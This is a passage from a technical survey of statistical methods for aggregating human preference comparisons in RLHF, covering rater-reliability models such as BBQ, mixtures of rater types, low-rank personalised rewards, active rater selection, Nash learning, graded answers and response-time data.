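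The fitting procedure for this model, called BBQ, first estimates how likely each vote is to be a real judgement, given the current scores. It then refits the scores and the values of q, weighting each vote by that probability, and repeats both steps. For a rater with q = 0.8 and a pair in which the scores give the favourite an 88% chance of winning, a vote for the favourite gets a weight of 0.88 and a vote against it gets 0.49.

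Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with two other methods. The first is a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that ignores rater reliability. The second is CrowdBT, a 2013 method that, like BBQ, estimates each rater's reliability, but does so by gradient descent, which may not converge. They resampled the raters in each dataset at least 1,000 times and counted how often each method's top item matched the top item in a reference ranking.

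| Votes | Reliability ignored | CrowdBT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, all raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| Language models (HUMAINE) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Language models (MT-Bench) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The raters were real, and the gain was large where many of them were careless. For language models, there was little room for improvement. The rest of the ranking also hardly changed. With unscreened raters, the rank correlation with the reference was about 0.84 for all three methods. Mabyduck, which sells evaluations of this kind, employed two of the three researchers and paid for the image study.

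Estimating a rater's reliability, q, takes a fair number of answers. Crowd workers in the image study gave fewer than 40 each. If the better item wins 80% of attentive votes, even 40 answers give an estimate of q with a standard error of about 0.25. With few raters or few answers per rater, BBQ did no better than the model without reliability.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when raters differ in reliability, modelling it gives strictly more precise scores, given enough data. For nearly even pairs and known reliabilities β, the number of labels needed is multiplied by (average β)² / (average of β²). If half the raters have β = 1 and half have β = 0.25, that saves 26%. The proof assumes that one true set of scores lies behind everyone's answers, and that raters differ only in how well they perceive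 it. This is reasonable for the kind of question the paper has in view, such as how hard a delivery route is.

This is much less reasonable when raters differ in taste. Suppose 80% of raters like short responses and choose the short response A over the long response B 95% of the time. The other 20% like long responses and choose B 95% of the time. Both groups are equally consistent. A wins 77% of the votes, so plain Bradley-Terry puts it ahead by 1.2. If BBQ gives the majority a quality of 1, the best-fitting value for the minority is 0, since any higher value predicts that they choose A more than half the time. The minority's votes then have no effect on the scores, and A's lead grows to 2.9.

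In the image data, raters who agreed more with the final ranking tended to have higher estimated quality (a correlation of 0.55 for screened and 0.72 for unscreened raters). Some unscreened raters agreed with the ranking less than half the time, and Aczel and colleagues count it as a success that BBQ reduced their influence. With so few answers, it is hard to tell whether those raters were guessing or wanted something else from the images. Asking them about the same pairs twice would have helped, because a rater who guesses at random gives the same answer half the time, while the minority in the example would do so about 90% of the time.

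### Mixtures of scores

A mixture model keeps the dissenters by giving each type of rater its own scores. If type k makes up a share πₖ of the answers,

P(A beats B) = π₁ · σ(sA₁ − sB₁) + π₂ · σ(sA₂ − sB₂) + …

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) add a guessing rate for each type and fit the resulting model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks whom a runaway car should sacrifice. They found three types. The largest, with 59% of the answers, spares children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, spares doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the third, with 15%, resembles neither. A single score would have shown only a weakened version of the majority view.

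The shares are of answers, not people, because the formula draws a new type for each vote. Chawla and colleagues ran their held-out tests only on choices by language models, so it is not known whether three types predict human votes better than one. In simulations, the method recovered up to four types well but was less accurate with five. The identification theorem in the section on raters who disagree covers anonymous pairs from only two types.

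Language models used as simulated raters may not judge on a single scale. Seven open-weight models judged every pair many times, and in nearly all cases no single set of scores could explain their choices, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. Mixtures mostly predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single scale. But the mixtures also had several components when some models judged which of two American cities has more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its components and 41st in the main one. A component can therefore be a recurring mistake, so a set of votes may contain fewer points of view than components.

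### A few weights per rater

Low-rank models let raters blend several shared tastes instead of belonging to one type. In Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), *LoRe*, a reward model outputs B basis rewards, and the reward for rater i is their weighted average:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢB · R_B(x, y)

Suppose one basis reward favours detail and gives two responses scores of 3 and 0, while another favours brevity and gives them 0 and 2. For a rater who puts 90% of the weight on detail, the detailed response scores 2.5 higher overall, and the rater picks it 92% of the time. For a rater who puts 10% of the weight on detail, it scores 1.5 lower, and the rater picks it 18% of the time.

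Training fits the basis rewards and every rater's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new rater, the developer keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reports that Shenfeld and colleagues found ten comparisons were enough to infer a new user's weights. But with five basis rewards, and so four free weights, the typical standard error of a score gap after ten comparisons would be about 1.3 on nearly even pairs, unless regularisation reduces it. That is precise enough to detect a strong preference, but not to predict choices between outputs the rater likes almost equally.

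Most of the data collection happens earlier, because learning the basis rewards requires a large dataset in which many identified people each answered several questions. The basis rewards also limit which raters can be represented later. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so no weights accurately represent a rater who dislikes what everyone in the original group liked. Representing a careless rater with ordinary tastes would require scaling down the usual weights, which the constraint also rules out unless some of the basis rewards offset each other. Freedman allows negative weights for this reason.

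Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts the choices of new users better than earlier personalised methods on several preference datasets. They also point out that such datasets can't show whether users would like the responses a personalised model writes, because researchers can no longer ask them. Researchers usually have a language model judge the responses instead, often one trained to reproduce a single ranking for everybody.

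A developer who must give everyone the same response still has to combine the personal rewards. Freedman uses a "jury" of these rewards to rank the candidate responses, then applies an explicit voting rule. The main rule is instant-runoff voting, because language models produce many near-copies of responses, and adding a near-copy doesn't change the outcome under this rule. The jury's make-up and the voting rule could each change the winner substantially. The jurors were simulated, with moral views assigned to represent the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

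### Choosing whom to ask

If raters differ, an active method can choose the rater as well as the pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a separate reliability for each subject, such as law or music. An answer from a rater with reliability β adds

β² · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ

to the information matrix, where z is the difference between the two responses' features and p = σ(β · score gap). The algorithm picks the combination of pair and rater that most increases the determinant, as in ordinary D-optimal design. The table shows the information that one answer gives about the size of a gap.

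| Score gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

For close pairs, one careful rater provides as much information as several ordinary ones. At a gap of 3, the careful rater is the worst choice because their answer is nearly certain in advance. A careless rater's occasional choice of the weaker output gives more information about the size of the gap, but only if the developer knows exactly how careless that rater is.

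The main theoretical results assume that the reliabilities are known. They show that the design is asymptotically D-optimal and that the resulting policy's loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels. In practice the developer has to estimate the reliabilities from earlier votes, and with 50 raters and five subjects there are 250 to estimate. Liu and colleagues did this with PRISM, which records who gave each answer, and report better reward estimates than existing selection methods. The problem of the consistent minority also affects these reliability estimates. A reliability model discounts the minority's votes after collecting them, whereas a selection rule built on it would mostly stop asking these people, so no later data could correct the mistake.

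Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from the opposite concern, that some people's preferences may be poorly represented in the data. A language model first predicts everybody's answers, and the developer then buys real answers to some of the questions. For each person, U is one minus the average squared error of the labels, with bought answers counted as having no error. The method, called WAPA, buys the answer with the largest gain in total welfare, which is roughly

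expected error removed × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The weight w is larger for members of any group the developer wants to favour. With ρ = 1, the last factor has no effect. With ρ = −5, a question for someone with U = 0.7 counts 2.5 times as much as an equally useful one for someone with U = 0.9.

The raters in the main experiments were simulated personas whose preferences a language model had assigned. Ding and colleagues also tried the selection step on stored answers from 3,130 real survey respondents, but these answered multiple-choice opinion questions, and no model was trained on them. The table gives U as a percentage for one collection of 77 personas. In every row but the first, 20% of comparisons had real labels. The favoured tenth was drawn at random.

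| Method | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Favoured tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random selection | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| BAL-PM | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for the favoured, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favouring a tenth of the personas raised their score by four points and lowered the others' scores only slightly. Ding and colleagues then used DPO to train a model on the labels from the setting in the last row. The model achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that real labels for every comparison would have produced, compared with 50% to 59% using BAL-PM.

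The division between groups explains little of that success, since varying the weights and ρ in two collections changed each of the trained model's scores on familiar personas by at most 0.13 points. WAPA's lead more likely comes from its estimates of which labels are wrong, which it gets from three much larger language models. Because a language model also produced the "true" preferences, large models may predict them more easily than they would predict people's. It is also optimistic to treat each bought answer as free of error, because real raters often reverse themselves on close pairs.

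Thirteen people ranked a sample of the trained models' responses. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, close to the 2.31 for training on all the true labels and better than the 2.75 for random selection. But they judged whether a response suited a written persona, not whether they liked it themselves.

### Learning a probability for every pair

General preference models directly estimate the probability that one response is preferred to another, without assigning each response a latent utility. The only constraint is that the probabilities of A beating B and B beating A sum to one. These models can therefore fit majority cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

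It takes a further step to decide what the language model should write. In a framework by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, which Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey describes, the language model maximises

average of Ψ(P(its response beats a reference response)) − τ · penalty

where Ψ is any non-decreasing function and the penalty is the same as in RLHF. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the best policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO. The log-odds put great value on near-certain wins. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, more than raising it from 50% to 90%. With Ψ(p) = p, it adds only 0.009.

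Against a fixed reference, each response still has a kind of score, its average value of Ψ. Nash learning removes even this by letting the opponent adapt. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 70%. With equal numbers of votes per pair, Bradley-Terry ranks B first because it has the highest average win rate, and RLHF without a penalty would always answer B, although most raters prefer A to B. The Nash solution answers A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. Each response wins exactly half its votes against this mixture, so no opponent can win more than half.

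Dropping the score has several drawbacks. Votes on A against B and B against C no longer help predict A against C unless a neural network happens to generalise. At the earlier rate of about 100 answers per free number, estimating the 4,950 probabilities in the first table would take about 495,000 answers, compared with 9,900 for 99 scores. Picking the best of 64 responses takes 64 evaluations of a reward model but up to 2,016 of a pairwise model. Developers also have no single measure of quality to weigh against length or cost, and users who send the same prompt may get different answers by design.

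Xing and Bakshi and colleagues found little sign of cycles in Chatbot Arena votes, so there is little reason to accept this drawback when comparing whole language models. Like Bradley-Terry, a Nash method cannot distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are each undecided.

### Ties and strength of preference

Letting raters give a graded answer adds information without modelling anyone's tastes. Suppose a rater perceives the true gap plus random noise, as in Bradley-Terry, and answers "about equal" if the result is between −1 and 1. Or suppose the rater has four options and says "much better" if the result is beyond 2 in either direction. The Fisher information per answer is then:

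| Score gap | Bare choice | With "about equal" | "Slightly" or "much" better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.11 |

Grades help little with close pairs. At a gap of 2, allowing ties almost halves the number of answers needed to measure the gap, and at a gap of 4, one four-way answer is as informative about the gap as six choices without grades. This advantage depends on knowing each rater's threshold between "slightly better" and "much better". Raters differ in how they use these terms, which is the kind of problem that made comparisons attractive. Giving each rater a personal threshold would add about as many parameters as a reliability model.

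Developers lose this information when they reduce graded answers to a bare choice, or drop ties as Xing did in the main Arena test.

### Response times and gaze

Response times take no extra effort to record. In the bar-judging task from the previous section, Xing found that a response time gave 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, far more than the choice did. The choice gave more information about which bar was closer to the target, at 0.33 bits. Distinguishing four equally likely sizes takes 2 bits, and therefore at least 57 response times.

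The same data support estimating a separate reliability for each rater. The score gap affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as much as the least sensitive participant's. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same as a one-step increase in the true difference. Longer looking may not cause the choice, because people may look longer at the bar they are already about to choose.

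### Telling raters what to look at

A developer can also try to change what raters notice. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did this with a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. A person first demonstrates the task, usually attending to some aspects, such as keeping the cup upright, and neglecting others, such as the distance to a bystander. The method keeps what the demonstrations taught about the first kind of feature, discards what they implied about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then picks pairs by expected information gain and tells the person which feature to focus on. The choice model has a separate attention βₗ for each feature:

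P(A beats B) = σ(Σ βₗ · wₗ · (feature l of A − feature l of B))

An instruction to focus on the bystander sets β to zero for everything else.

In simulations without instructions, the corrected starting point improved the learned behaviour by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with standard active learning. Twelve people then tried the old and corrected starting points, each with and without instructions, answering ten questions for each of two tasks. The corrected starting point and the instructions both significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants also found the questions easier with instructions.

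The robot in this study was told which features the demonstrations had neglected, so the result does not reflect errors it might make in identifying them itself. Participants were also given the objectives and shown good examples, so they were applying a set standard rather than expressing their own tastes. Their task was more like checking an answer about tax for errors than choosing between two poems.

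In the simulations, instructions helped most in the first few questions, but when there was only one neglected feature, the learned behaviour then got worse. Someone who looks only at the distance to the bystander provides no information on how much that distance should matter relative to spilling the coffee. One participant complained about not knowing how to weigh the named feature against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the neglected features become clear, but have not tested when to do so.
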